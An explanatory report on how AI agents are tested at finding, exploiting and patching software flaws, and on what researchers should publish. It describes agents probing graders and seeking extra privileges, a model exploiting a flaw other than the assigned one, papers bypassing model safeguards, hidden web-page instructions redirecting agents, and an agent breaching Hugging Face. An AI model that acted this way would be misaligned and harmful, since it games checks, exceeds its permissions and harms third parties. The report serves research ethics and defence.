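# Limits on publishing security tests of AI agents that find, exploit and patch software flaws

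## What a security test of an AI agent contains, and what could be misused

A security test of an AI agent measures how well a language model can find flaws in software, attack a computer through them, or repair them. AI companies run these tests before they release a model, government institutes run them to track what models can do, and academics run them to compare models. Each group publishes part of what it built and found. Other researchers need this material to check the results, and defenders learn from it where to expect attacks. Researchers withhold some material because it would also help attackers. Deciding what to withhold became harder during 2026, as agents went from crashing well-defended programs to taking control of them.

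### One small program

A program that shows photographs with their captions might have a space in memory with room for a 200-character caption. Each picture file contains the length of its caption, and the program copies that many characters into the space. The programmer forgot to check that the caption would fit. That omission is a *vulnerability*, a defect that lets someone break a security property of a program. Here, the property is that opening a picture must not let its sender change anything else in the computer's memory.

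To test what an AI can do with a software flaw, such as a missing check in a picture viewer, researchers use an *agent*, a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools in repeated steps. It might open a source file, make a test picture, run the viewer on it, look at the result and try again. A model by itself only produces text, so the researchers also need a *harness*, the software that gives the model its tools, carries out its actions and records them. The viewer with its set-up and tests, running on machines the researchers control, is a *fixture*. If the researchers removed the check on purpose, the flaw is a *planted defect*.

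Suppose the agent makes a picture with a 5,000-character caption and the viewer crashes. The picture is a *proof of vulnerability*, an input that shows a defect can be reached or triggered. Showing that an attacker could do harm with the bug requires an *exploit*, an input or program that turns a vulnerability into a real security effect, such as a picture that makes the viewer run a command chosen by the sender. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction in its account of tests at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Getting from the crash to the exploit is usually the hard part, because the attacker has to control exactly what lands in memory and get past defences designed to prevent this.

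A *patch* is a change that removes the vulnerability, in this case one line that rejects captions over 200 characters. Until a patch exists, the vulnerability is called a *zero-day*. After the patch is released, the vulnerability is still dangerous on every computer without it.

The *grader* is the automatic check that decides whether an exploit or a patch succeeded. For an exploit, it might look for a random secret that only a successful intruder could have read. For a patch, it gives the repaired viewer the old exploit and then some ordinary pictures, because a patch that made the viewer reject every picture would block the exploit but leave the viewer useless. The *trace* is the step-by-step record of the agent's run, with its prompts, reasoning, tool calls and outputs.

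### What there is to publish

Nearly every part of such a test has some value to a defender, an attacker and a scientist who wants to check the result.

| Part | Defender | Attacker | Checking scientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target programs | Practice material for staff and scanning tools | A ready-made laboratory with the vulnerable version running | The same starting point as the original test |
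| Harness code | A base for an agent that searches the defender's own code | The same base, pointed at someone else's code | A way to separate the model's skill from the help its tools gave |
| Prompts | Wording that gets a useful audit out of a model | Wording that gets an attack out of it | The hints the agent had |
| Graders | A test for the defender's own patches | An automatic signal for improving an exploit by trial and error | The exact meaning of "success" |
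| Reference exploits and patches | Evidence of severity, and a fix | A working attack on unpatched machines, or a map to one | Proof that the task has a solution |
| Traces | Steps to detect or block | A worked lesson with the dead ends marked, often with the exploit inside | Evidence of cheating, luck or recall |
| Scores | Warning of what attackers will soon be able to do | A hint about which model to use | A claim, without the means to test it |

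Some parts of a test stay useful to an attacker longer than others. The exploit for the photo viewer is useless once every copy is patched, but good harness code also works on other programs.

Publishing a test's grader lets other researchers find its errors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on the model it released in September, describes running a public benchmark called SEC-bench Pro and finding that its grader could not identify the cause of a crash accurately enough. OpenAI sent the maintainer an improvement. If the grader had been secret, outsiders would probably have kept quoting the benchmark's scores.

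Traces can reveal a different kind of error. In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) describe a public test of exploit-writing and an automatic audit of its runs. The audit found 429 submissions with a hard-coded memory address, a shortcut that fails when the memory layout changes, and 19 cases of agents probing the grader or trying to gain extra privileges. None of this earned credit, but readers could not verify that from the scores alone. Lee and Brumley published their code, containers and the traces of the publicly available models.

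### Why the defensive half does not come apart from the offensive half

A patch can show attackers where a flaw is, even if the exploit is withheld. The patch for the photo viewer is one line that compares the caption's length with 200, and anyone who reads it learns which field to attack in every copy without that line. ExploitBench relies on this by giving its agents the patch along with the vulnerable source code, so they can find the faulty lines by reading the patch. Each of the nine models that Lee and Brumley tested reached the patched code on at least 38 of the 41 flaws. Many of the patches also came with a test that triggers part of the problem, which careful programmers add to keep an old bug from returning.

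Defensive work also depends on attacks. A repaired viewer that survives the 5,000-character picture may still fail on a cleverer one, so a test of a patch is only as reliable as the attacks it uses. Maintainers with many crash reports also need to know which crashes an attacker could use to take control, and the direct way to find out is to try. Lee and Brumley say of their own test that if an agent can turn a reported crash into control, that crash should be patched before the others.

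OpenAI faced the same difficulty as a seller. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, it said the version on general release would review code for security and patch it but refuse to write proof-of-concept exploits. It also listed the validation of vulnerabilities and proofs of concept among the defensive work it planned to open up through Daybreak, its programme for defenders. Because the task was the same in both cases, OpenAI based access to that kind of work on who the user was.

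### ExploitBench and what changed in 2026

V8 is the engine that runs JavaScript and WebAssembly, the two kinds of program a web page can contain, in Chrome, Edge and much server software. Because V8 runs untrusted code, its developers have added defences. One of them, the V8 sandbox, confines a misbehaving script to an isolated region of memory. Google pays $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for a flaw of the kind ExploitBench uses.

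Lee and Brumley collected 41 V8 flaws that already had patches. For each they built a container with the source code, compiled versions from before and after the patch, and ordinary debugging tools. The agent has six tools, which fetch the task, run commands, list files, read files, write files, and submit an attempt to the grader. It gets 300 turns and no example exploit.

Many earlier benchmarks counted a crash as success. Lee and Brumley instead defined a ladder of 16 capabilities in five tiers:

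- reaching the patched code (two capabilities);
- triggering the flaw, so that the old and new builds behave differently (three);
- gaining limited control of memory inside the sandbox (four);
- locating, reading or writing memory outside it (five);
- taking over the program, first by steering what it executes next and finally by *arbitrary code execution*, which means running any code the attacker likes (two).

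The grader sets fresh random challenges in three rounds and gives credit only if the submission passes all of them. The grading does not use a language model.

In May 2026, eight publicly available models mostly got no further than the third tier. Of these, only GPT-5.5 reached arbitrary code execution, on a single flaw and inside OpenAI's own harness. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release, reached it on 18 of the 41 flaws in the main set-up. Cheng and colleagues report 21 of 41 for this model because they include results from a second set-up, in which the harness prompted the agent to continue or finish. They expected models of that level to become widely available within six to twelve months.

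OpenAI reported 100% for GPT-6 Astra in early September. Its system card defines the figure precisely. The model makes five attempts at each flaw. If any of the five achieves arbitrary code execution, the flaw counts as 16 out of 16; otherwise it counts as the number of different capabilities that the five attempts showed between them, divided by 16. The score is the average over the 41 flaws:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{41}\sum_{i=1}^{41} s_i, \qquad s_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if any attempt ran arbitrary code} \\ c_i/16 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

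where $c_i$ is the number of capabilities shown on flaw $i$. An average of 100% is possible only if every $s_i$ equals 1, so Astra ran arbitrary code at least once in five attempts on all 41 tasks. Lower scores do not translate so neatly. The 78.5% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mixes full credit with partial credit and is not the share of flaws it exploited, so it cannot sit beside Mythos Preview's 21 of 41.

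OpenAI obtained the perfect score without the safeguards of the public product, and the target was the JavaScript engine in a production-like build, which is less than a full browser. In one task, Astra failed with the flaw it had been given and got in using a different old flaw that it recalled from memory. OpenAI suspects that the model's exposure to historical flaws inflated the result.

The company therefore built a second set from 20 V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra scored 39.0% on it, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, or 11.5% under looser limits. Some of the 20 flaws may not allow code execution, so the highest possible score is unknown. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) records that the model found two zero-days during this test and used them as part of an attack. This matters for publication because the traces contained unpatched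 flaws even though the researchers had chosen only patched ones.

OpenAI's experts then gave Astra real, hardened products and no advice. Astra built a working attack on a browser in 29 hours, needed 12 more to adapt it to the official release, and took control of an operating-system kernel within 12 hours. OpenAI withheld the product names and how the attacks worked. On a test of real software and hardware by Irregular, an outside laboratory, Astra solved 86 of 226 tasks, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but broke none of the fully hardened targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes one success, in which Astra found a flaw in an up-to-date mobile device that let an app change text messages it had permission only to read.

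Agents improved just as quickly at attacking whole networks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, builds *cyber ranges*, simulated company networks in which an agent has to chain many steps together. In April, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step range that AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. The hardest of the ranges AISI built later, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models solved it in every completed run, again with safeguards off, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

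*Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) reports that the model's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The test range had no defenders watching, and a set-up error gave the model a head start, so the result is weaker evidence about how the model would fare against a well-run company than about the speed of change since April. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

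A vendor can make its own model refuse to write exploits, but it can't control open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In mid-2026 AISI found that two open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 it had measured a gap of six to ten months. AISI cautioned that this did not predict whether open models would match the jump in capability that came with Mythos Preview. If they do, people running capable models outside any vendor's control will be able to use a published harness or trace within months.

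### The limits

Researchers run their fixtures on their own machines so that a successful exploit harms nobody else. The harness or the operating system restricts the agent to *scoped tools*, a fixed list of permitted tools, files and network addresses. Researchers also keep the agent away from every *third-party system*, meaning a computer, account or service whose owner has not agreed to the test. Before they publish, they apply *redaction*, removing or replacing the parts of a trace or result that would help an attacker. They also use *coordinated disclosure*, telling a program's maintainers about a flaw privately and publishing only after a fix or a deadline, and *controlled access*, giving withheld material only to approved applicants.

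## How authors justify publication, and what conferences require

Researchers who publish a security test usually defend the decision in an ethics statement near the end of the paper. *Cybench* (2024) has one of the most detailed. Zhang, Perry and colleagues built this benchmark from *capture-the-flag* contests, in which teams break into practice programs to find a hidden string. They released their code and data, and later groups borrowed their reasons for doing so.

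The Cybench team justified publishing its agent by comparing it with Metasploit, an open-source toolkit of ready-made exploits. Both are *dual-use*, meaning that they serve defence and attack. *Penetration testers*, whom companies hire to attack their systems, use Metasploit every day, but criminals can download it too. Citing earlier work on such tools, the team argued that restrictions can hurt law-abiding users most, because attackers can turn to black markets. It also argued that one more agent would add little risk because similar ones were already public, that governments considering regulation lacked measurements of what agents could do, and that other scientists could not check the results without the code.

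The team admitted that release might speed up development of stronger attack agents, but agents in 2024 were weak. In the main experiment, the best of eight models solved 17.5% of the tasks without help, and none solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes.

In *BountyBench* (2025), Zhang, Ji and colleagues tested agents on 25 real software systems with 40 flaws that had earned their finders rewards. They repeated the Cybench arguments and added that their benchmark also tests patching, which favours defenders. *CyberGym* (2025) stresses that every flaw was patched at least three months before the researchers included it. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) also uses only disclosed and repaired flaws, though its impact statement concedes that the work could make attacks easier. *HackWorld* (2025), which tests agents on web applications, justifies publication partly on the grounds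 that similar frameworks are already public. Like Cybench and BountyBench, *MobileCybench* (2026) releases its benchmark, but it withholds the agents' exploits and run logs.

Some researchers withhold much more. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) reports anonymised outcomes but omits the private targets, exploit instructions, patches and raw traces. The argument for withholding is that an attack agent lets less skilled people carry out attacks that used to take years of training. It runs against any target its user names, including systems whose owners never agreed to the test. It also becomes stronger whenever someone connects a better model, even if its publishers do no further work.

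### What a publication adds

Each of these arguments holds for only some publications. The useful test is a publication's marginal effect, meaning what it adds to what attackers and defenders already have. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) set out how to think about this effect in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. They wrote after OpenAI delayed releasing its text generator GPT-2 in 2019, when both sides of the dispute over the delay were borrowing arguments from computer security.

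On the attacker's side, Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. The most capable attackers gain little because they could have worked it out themselves, and the least capable gain little because they cannot apply it. Most of the gain goes to people in between, in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Where that zone lies depends on what researchers publish. A finished exploit for the photo viewer helps anyone who can run a program, while a paragraph describing the unchecked caption helps only someone who can write the exploit.

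On the defender's side, they also ask whether a fix exists and how much it costs to distribute. Software flaws are usually easier to fix than flaws in locks, because a vendor can often write a patch within weeks and send it out over the internet. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system. A patch can stop an exploit from working, but a harness, like the master-key method, has no such easy remedy.

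For each part $i$ of a publication, the comparison can take the form of an inequality:

$$d_i\,(p_i' - p_i) + s_i \;>\; a_i\,(q_i' - q_i)$$

On the left, $d_i$ is the number of defenders who could use the part, each with a chance $p_i$ of preventing a serious incident if the part is not published and $p_i'$ if it is. $s_i$ is the value of letting other people check and build on the result, measured in prevented incidents. Shevlane and Dafoe's framework covers only security, but they say a decision to publish should also weigh such benefits. On the right, $a_i$ is the number of attackers who could use the part, each with a chance $q_i$ of causing a serious incident without publication and $q_i'$ with it. If the left side is larger, publishing that part does more good than harm.

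**All the numbers in this table are invented.** They describe a test built around the photo viewer, with 200 companies that use it and 50 attackers who could run an exploit but not write one. The harness also works on other programs, so more defenders and attackers can use it.

| Part | Incidents defenders prevent | Value of checking | Incidents attackers add | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader | 200 × 0.03 = 6 | 2 | 50 × 0.02 = 1 | 8 > 1: publish |
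| Exploit, on the day of the patch | 200 × 0.02 = 4 | 1 | 50 × 0.36 = 18 | 5 < 18: withhold |
| Exploit, a year later | 200 × 0.005 = 1 | 1 | 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 | 2 > 0.5: publish |
| Harness, with current models | 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 | 2 | 500 × 0.01 = 5 | 12 > 5: publish |
| Harness, with much stronger models | 1,000 × 0.015 = 15 | 2 | 500 × 0.05 = 25 | 17 < 25: withhold |

The exploit becomes safer to publish as users install the patch, but the harness in this example becomes less safe as people connect newer models to it. It meets the standard for publication with current models but fails it later, when the researchers can no longer take it back. They would therefore have to judge it by the models people are likely to connect to it during its useful life.

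Real researchers don't have numbers like these. The closest they have to a measurement is the "Task Weaponization Score" in *CyberDualEval* (2026), which estimates how much a model's answer reduces the effort still needed for real misuse. The score measures a marginal effect, but it applies to answers from models, and someone would have to adapt it before using it on a published harness or trace.

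The sum also ignores who gets hurt. In that respect it covers only part of the Menlo Report, ethical guidance for research on information technology that the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012. The report has four principles:

- *beneficence*: increase benefits and reduce harms;
- *respect for persons*: take account of people's right to decide what happens to them;
- *justice*: share benefits and burdens fairly;
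- *respect for law and public interest*: obey the law, and be open and accountable.

The inequality is a form of beneficence. A release that saves ten large companies and ruins two small ones that never installed the patch could satisfy it, but the small companies could object under the other principles. Happe and Cito (2025), in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, connect the principles to things a paper can report. For instance, they place ethics review under respect for persons and vulnerability disclosure under respect for law and public interest.

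### Testing the reasons

One justification for publishing an exploit is that the flaw is already public. Publication then adds little risk if most machines have the patch and attackers already have an exploit. CyberGym's three-month wait allows time for patching. Industry data cited by Landolt and colleagues put the average time to fix a known flaw in the software sector at about 63 days, so the wait covers the average case but not the slow ones. Attackers may still lack an exploit after a patch is public. The ExploitBench flaws all had public patches, yet Google was still offering to pay for a first working exploit of each. BountyBench's appendix prints two exploits that agents wrote for one flaw, but they added little because a public report on that flaw already existed.

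The claim that attackers have equivalent tools is probably true of state intelligence services, but Shevlane and Dafoe warn against considering only the most capable attackers, because many others have less talent and computing power. They also reject the arguments that someone else will publish the same thing anyway and that earlier papers make a new one harmless. They say a researcher should instead ask which decision the whole field ought to follow. This objection applies directly to agent benchmarks, since the Cybench team pointed to earlier releases, the BountyBench team pointed to Cybench, and MobileCybench cites both. Small increases in risk from each release may add up to a large one.

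Their rule makes the inequality stricter because $q_i$ becomes what attackers could do if researchers in general withheld that kind of material. The rule seems right for a new kind of release. But one group protects nobody by keeping its copy of an exploit secret once a working copy of the same exploit is on a public website.

Policymakers need measurements, and the BountyBench team could point to the use of an earlier benchmark, Cybench, by the US and UK AI safety institutes and Anthropic. But a regulator needs a score, a description of the tasks and some assurance that the grader works, all of which it can get without a public archive of exploits. An institute that wants to repeat the test can receive the remaining material privately. The need for measurements is therefore a stronger reason to publish scores and methods than to publish attacks.

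Good evidence also shows that defenders benefit from capable tools. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) report in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* that Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in its Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with a monthly average of 21.5 in 2025. Claude Mythos Preview accounted for 271 fixes in a single release. However, Mozilla had access to the model through a restricted programme, so the example shows the value of giving defenders a tool but is little evidence about the effects of giving it to everyone.

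More findings can also burden defenders. The maintainers of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, received so many poor AI-generated reports that they stopped paying rewards in early 2026. Only 5% of the reports in 2025 were valid, compared with about 15% over the longer term. The reports then improved, but the project's founder was soon spending hours a day on the good ones.

Arguments for withholding also need evidence. A tool that lowers the skill needed for one step matters less if another step is the obstacle. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, give the example of fraudulent emails. Language models can write convincing ones cheaply, but US figures for 2023 showed no notable rise in reported attacks after the release of ChatGPT. Lukošiūtė and Swanda suggest that writing the emails may never have been the main obstacle. Attackers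 adopt a tool when it cuts their costs, lets them reach many more victims, needs little expertise or helps them evade defences, and benchmark scores don't directly measure any of these.

That was a fair reason for doubt at the start of 2025. By July 2026, researchers had documented a ransomware operation in which a language model did all the work, and attackers had used an open-source harness to break into Thailand's Ministry of Finance automatically. Happe and colleagues cite both cases. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that reuse against a target the attacker chose is no longer hypothetical.

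The weakness of agents reassured the Cybench team in 2024, but it is no longer a reason for release, given the results of Lee and Brumley and later tests. The team had warned that agents might soon outperform older tools. Cybench's code has stayed public while the models have changed, which is the situation described in the last row of the invented table.

### Who gets a tool first

Giving the same tool to everyone at once may leave defenders no better off. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models this for AI companies deciding when to release a model. The analysis applies to research papers only by analogy, but it explains why the timing of publication can matter as much as the content.

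Their model is a *Stackelberg game*, in which one player moves first and the others respond. The AI company decides how many weeks' head start defenders get with a new AI model before attackers have it. A head start of zero is an ordinary public release, and the company can also withhold the model from both sides. A defender and an attacker then race over each vulnerability in weekly rounds. The defender must find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take another nine weeks to install everywhere. The attacker must either find the flaw and write an exploit, or wait for the patch and reverse-engineer an exploit from it.

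Each attempted step succeeds with a probability that depends on the model the player is using. If the probability is $\kappa$ per week, the step takes $1/\kappa$ weeks on average. With the rates that Landolt and colleagues assign to Mythos Preview, the average times for a single flaw are:

$$\text{attacker: } \frac{1}{0.31} + \frac{1}{0.26} \approx 7 \text{ weeks}$$

$$\text{defender: } \frac{1}{0.31} + \frac{1}{0.31} + \frac{1}{0.37} + 1 \approx 10 \text{ weeks}$$

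The attacker is ready about three weeks before the patch ships, even though each of the defender's steps is at least as likely to succeed as the attacker's. If the attacker has only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, the rates drop to 0.22 and 0.14. Finding the flaw and writing the exploit then take nearly 12 weeks in total, and on average the patch ships first.

In the full game, replacing GPT-4o with Mythos Preview on both sides raised the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and barely changed the defender's losses. A 24-week head start with Mythos Preview brought the frequency back to 0.27. When Landolt and colleagues varied the rates at random, some head start remained the company's best choice in 80% to 95% of draws for each new model.

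These results depend on uncertain inputs. The rates come from five "experts", all played by the same language model, GPT-5.1, which read benchmark results in different roles. The cost to the company of waiting is assumed, so the 24 weeks is an illustration, not a recommendation. The analysis also assumes that nothing leaks to attackers during the head start.

The comparison of the two pipelines is more reliable. A defender has to complete more steps than an attacker, and the speed of writing and testing patches affected the defender's losses more than any other rate. If that carries over to publications, researchers help defenders most by releasing patch tests and graders early and exploits late.

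### How agents differ from older hacking tools

Cybench assumes that agents are like earlier hacking tools when it compares them to Metasploit. Happe and colleagues disagree, because they find that an agent's behaviour, impact and users are indeterminate.

A language model may choose different actions on each run, and its explanation of them may be made up afterwards, whereas a traditional scanner follows fixed rules and gives mostly the same output each time. Users can also replace the model in a published harness. The success rate of cochise, a published penetration-testing agent, rose by a factor of 16 to 25 when a new generation of models arrived around November 2025.

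A traditional exploit works against one flaw, so its writer can warn the vendor and wait for a patch before publishing. A general agent isn't tied to one flaw, so its developer has no particular vendor to warn. The agent may also stray from its intended target, for example if a web page it reads contains hidden instructions to attack another site.

Penetration testers used to spend years learning the trade, including its rules about permission and harm. Someone can now get the capability without that training by paying a few dollars for a model and typing a request.

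Happe and colleagues accept that each kind of unpredictability has existed before. *Fuzzers*, programs that throw random inputs at software to make it crash, find unpredictable flaws, but running them well used to require substantial infrastructure. A network scanner can have unpredictable effects in a power plant, but few people can get near one. Metasploit gave many people access to exploits, but it had a fixed set of attacks and its operator chose the target. In each case the predictable features limited the unpredictable one, and agents remove all of those limits at once.

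Ethical frameworks disagree on whether and how to release these tools. *Value-sensitive design*, which builds values such as permission and accountability into a technology, favours constrained deployment, in which the agent refuses some actions unless a human authorises them. Under the stricter rule "first, do no harm", developers should withhold a tool if it helps attackers much more than defenders. The hacker tradition of *full disclosure* favours publishing flaws and tools, because this puts pressure on vendors and lets every defender prepare. Value-sensitive design also favours open code, since people can inspect it, but an attacker who can read the code can also remove its safeguards.

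Gatekeeping can also hinder defenders. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face staff wanted to use an Anthropic model to investigate, but it refused because of its cybersecurity safeguards, so they used an open-weight model instead.

The frameworks also differ on who is to blame if a published agent causes harm years later. On one view, everyone who contributed to the harm is responsible by default, including the researcher. On another, people are responsible only for what they could reasonably have foreseen. Happe and colleagues imagine a tool-maker whose good safeguards are bypassed by a later model in a way nobody could have predicted, and they find it hard to blame that person. This defence is weaker for anyone publishing now, after a change of model raised one agent's success rate at least sixteenfold. Researchers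 can now foresee that models will improve, even if they may not be able to predict exactly how one will bypass a safeguard.

As a compromise, they recommend that defensive research come first, with its attack components behind controlled access. They also say researchers who do publish a harness should state which actions it refuses, which it cannot reliably prevent, and what someone could do by modifying it.

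### What six conferences require

Much of this is voluntary until a researcher wants to present the work at a conference. Happe and Cito compared the 2026 rules of six security conferences: USENIX Security, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P), its European counterpart (EuroS&P), the ACM's CCS and AsiaCCS, and NDSS. In the table, "if relevant" means that a rule applies only to some papers or that a conference only encourages the item, and a dash means that they found no such rule.

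| Item | USENIX Security | IEEE S&P | EuroS&P | CCS | NDSS | AsiaCCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ethics section | Required | Required | – | If relevant | If relevant | – |
| Analysis of everyone affected | Required | – | – | If relevant | – | – |
| Weighing of benefits and harms | Required | If relevant | Required | If relevant | Required | – |
| Measures to reduce harm | Required | If relevant | – | If relevant | If relevant | – |
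| Discussion of misuse | If relevant | – | – | If relevant | – | – |
| Report on ethics-board review | If relevant | If relevant | – | If relevant | If relevant | – |
| Coordinated disclosure of flaws | If relevant | If relevant | – | If relevant | If relevant | – |
| Rejection possible on ethical grounds | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All six conferences can reject a paper on ethical grounds, but they differ widely in how much guidance they give authors. EuroS&P and AsiaCCS have only a sentence or two on ethics. USENIX Security has a long guideline, which requires authors to consider how publication may affect people "now and in the future" (quoted in Li 2026, *Ethics in Security and Privacy 2*, a university lecture). Future effects are especially relevant to a harness, because what it can do depends on models that do not exist yet. If authors cannot reduce a harm, USENIX Security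 expects them to list it as unmitigated.

ACM CCS tells authors that approval by a university ethics board is neither strictly necessary nor always sufficient. These boards mainly protect people who take part in research, and a test in which an agent attacks a container on the researchers' own machine has no human participants.

The same conferences also want research that others can check, which could conflict with their other rules. In 2026, USENIX required authors to submit with each paper all the *artefacts* needed to evaluate it, such as code, data and scripts. An "Open Science" appendix had to list them and explain any omission. Accepted reasons included licences, harm to the people studied, and the need to prevent an attack method from being used before defences are in place. An author could therefore withhold an exploit and still comply with the policy if the appendix explained why.

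The 2026 wording made acceptance depend on keeping every submitted artefact public, which gave researchers with a dangerous exploit a reason not to show it even to the reviewers. In July 2026, USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026) changed this for the 2027 conference. It asks authors to submit artefacts to the reviewers whenever possible and to mark the ones that will stay private, and it lists "adversarial risk" as an acceptable reason. Only the committee members assigned to the paper may see them. At least a few independent people can then examine an exploit that stays private, although other scientists still lose the chance to reproduce the result.

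The same announcement made the ethics appendix voluntary, though USENIX, the strictest conference in the table, strongly encourages one. Reviewers will still judge the ethics of each paper and can still reject it. Authors must also still explain any missing artefacts. For agent research, this rule may be more useful than a compulsory ethics appendix, since authors have to account for specific files. But it sets no standard for a good explanation, and an author who writes that an exploit is dangerous has arguably complied.

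### What papers on attack agents report

Happe and Cito also checked what researchers write when they publish agents that can attack. For their audit, updated in 2026, they searched an academic publication database in June and kept 35 of 215 results. They then added 19 papers by following citations of two early papers. All 54 papers, from 2023 to 2026, present a working penetration-testing prototype driven by a language model.

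Happe and Cito scored each paper on eleven dimensions, drawn from the Menlo principles and the conference rules, with one addition of their own about future models. Happe coded the papers and discussed difficult cases with Cito. Two language models then coded the same papers as a check, and both researchers reviewed every disagreement.

| Dimension | What the 54 papers report |
|---|---|
| Ethics statement | 37% have a separate section; another 31% discuss ethics elsewhere in the text |
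| Who is affected, and who benefits | All name at least one group that benefits; 56% name two or more |
| Benefits and harms | 44% mention both; 7% weigh them and explain the decision |
| Dual use | 57% recognise it; 35% give a concrete example |
| Future models | 17% discuss them; 4% say that misuse could grow |
| Protection of the experiment | 91% describe a measure; 33% describe more than one |
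| Ethics review | One paper reports an ethics screening; nine others might have needed review and report none |
| New vulnerabilities | One paper found one and disclosed it |
| Bypassed model safeguards | 17% bypassed them and none told the vendor; another 6% chose a model with weaker safeguards |
| Release | 39% released code; another 11% printed attack prompts; 7% withheld code for security reasons or limited access; 43% say nothing |
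| Advice for defenders | 31% give some; 7% give advice specific to language models |

The main finding is that 57% of the papers acknowledge dual use, but only 15% report a concrete countermeasure. Happe and Cito define a concrete countermeasure as disclosing a vulnerability or a bypass, limiting access for security reasons, or giving defenders advice specific to language models. If general advice, such as keeping software up to date, is also counted, the share rises to about a third. Of the 31 papers that acknowledge dual use, 48% report no countermeasure of any kind.

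The 91% that protect the experiment use sandboxes, virtual machines or a human who approves commands. Happe and Cito observe that "safeguards commonly protect the experiment, not the public". These measures stop an agent from damaging the laboratory or leaving the test environment, but anyone who downloads the code can remove them.

Of the 27 papers that released code or attack prompts, 70% recognised dual use and 41% offered at least general advice to defenders, compared with 44% and 26% of the 27 papers that released neither. One possible reason for the difference is that researchers who publish an attack tool feel they have to defend the decision.

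The audit behind the 15% figure excludes systems that only generate exploits. It also excludes benchmarks and other evaluations of what models can do, so Cybench, BountyBench and ExploitBench would not qualify. Happe and Cito coded only what the papers report, and a team may have taken precautions that it never wrote down. The 43% that don't mention release could include several groups that withheld code on purpose. When Happe and Cito counted all of these papers as taking countermeasures, and counted general advice as a countermeasure too, the share rose to 70%. They then also counted every paper that protected its own laboratory as recognizing the danger, which put recognition at 96%. Even on this most generous count, a gap remained between recognition and countermeasures.

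Most of the papers also predate the 2026 rules. Newer ones may look better, but Happe and Cito doubt that the rules will change much beyond appearances. A researcher can describe who might be harmed without preventing any harm. If an agent uses known attacks in an isolated laboratory, there is nothing for an ethics board to review or a vendor to patch. Happe and Cito suggest that conferences ask directly how authors will release the agent and what defenders can do against it.

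## Test programs run on the researchers' own machines

Most of the precautions that Happe and Cito found in papers on attack agents protect the laboratory. The simplest is to let the agent attack only a test program on the researchers' own machines. The researchers usually know which flaw the program contains, so a grader can check the agent's answer. They can also reset the program and repeat the test.

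The flaw in a test program can be artificial, historical or still unknown when the test begins. Its origin affects how well the results apply to other software and how much of the test the researchers can safely publish.

### Building a fixture

In this invented example, an archive extractor unpacks a compressed file, such as a ZIP file, into a folder the user chooses. The archive stores a name for each file inside it, and the extractor fails to check that the name leads to a place inside the chosen folder. A hostile archive can therefore write a file elsewhere on the disk, which a criminal might use to replace a program the computer runs later. In the test, the agent only has to create a harmless text file as a marker in a neighbouring folder.

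The researchers build the fixture in six steps:

1. They choose or plant a defect. Here they take an ordinary open-source extractor and delete its path check.
2. They pin the version of the extractor and of every library it uses, because an update could restore the check or change how the flaw behaves.
3. They package everything in a container, an isolated bundle that holds a program with all the files it needs and runs the same way on another machine. This container has the permitted folder, the neighbouring folder and no network connection.
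4. They write a grader.
5. They write a reference exploit, which proves that an agent can reach the flaw, and a reference patch, which proves that an agent can repair it.
6. They run controls, which are submissions whose correct result they already know, before any agent tries the task.

Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Pressure*, used a similar procedure at Amazon, where they trained some models to hide flaws in code changes and others to spot them. They pinned each application to the digest of its container image, a fingerprint that changes if anything in the image changes. They accepted a planted defect only if an exploit worked on the weakened application and failed on the original. For the first application, a language model proposed 112 places for a defect, and 41 passed this test.

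### What the grader checks

To test the extractor, the agent submits an archive. The grader opens it in a fresh container that the agent has never touched, since an agent with a command line could otherwise create the marker itself. Each run also has a new random token, which the agent must put inside the marker. The grader confirms that the neighbouring folder is empty, runs the extractor and looks there for a file with the right token. Then it does the same with the patched extractor. Let $M$ equal 1 if the marker appears and 0 if it doesn't. The exploit $x$ succeeds if this product equals 1:

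$$M_{\text{vulnerable}}(x)\,\times\,\bigl(1 - M_{\text{patched}}(x)\bigr)$$

The second run rules out an archive that escapes through some other flaw. *CyberGym* applies the same rule to crashes. An input must crash the unpatched program but not the patched one. The rule fails if the patch is incomplete. CyberGym's agents produced 759 inputs that crashed patched programs. When the researchers investigated, they found 18 historical patches that had only partly fixed the flaw, and they replaced the builds containing those patches with later ones.

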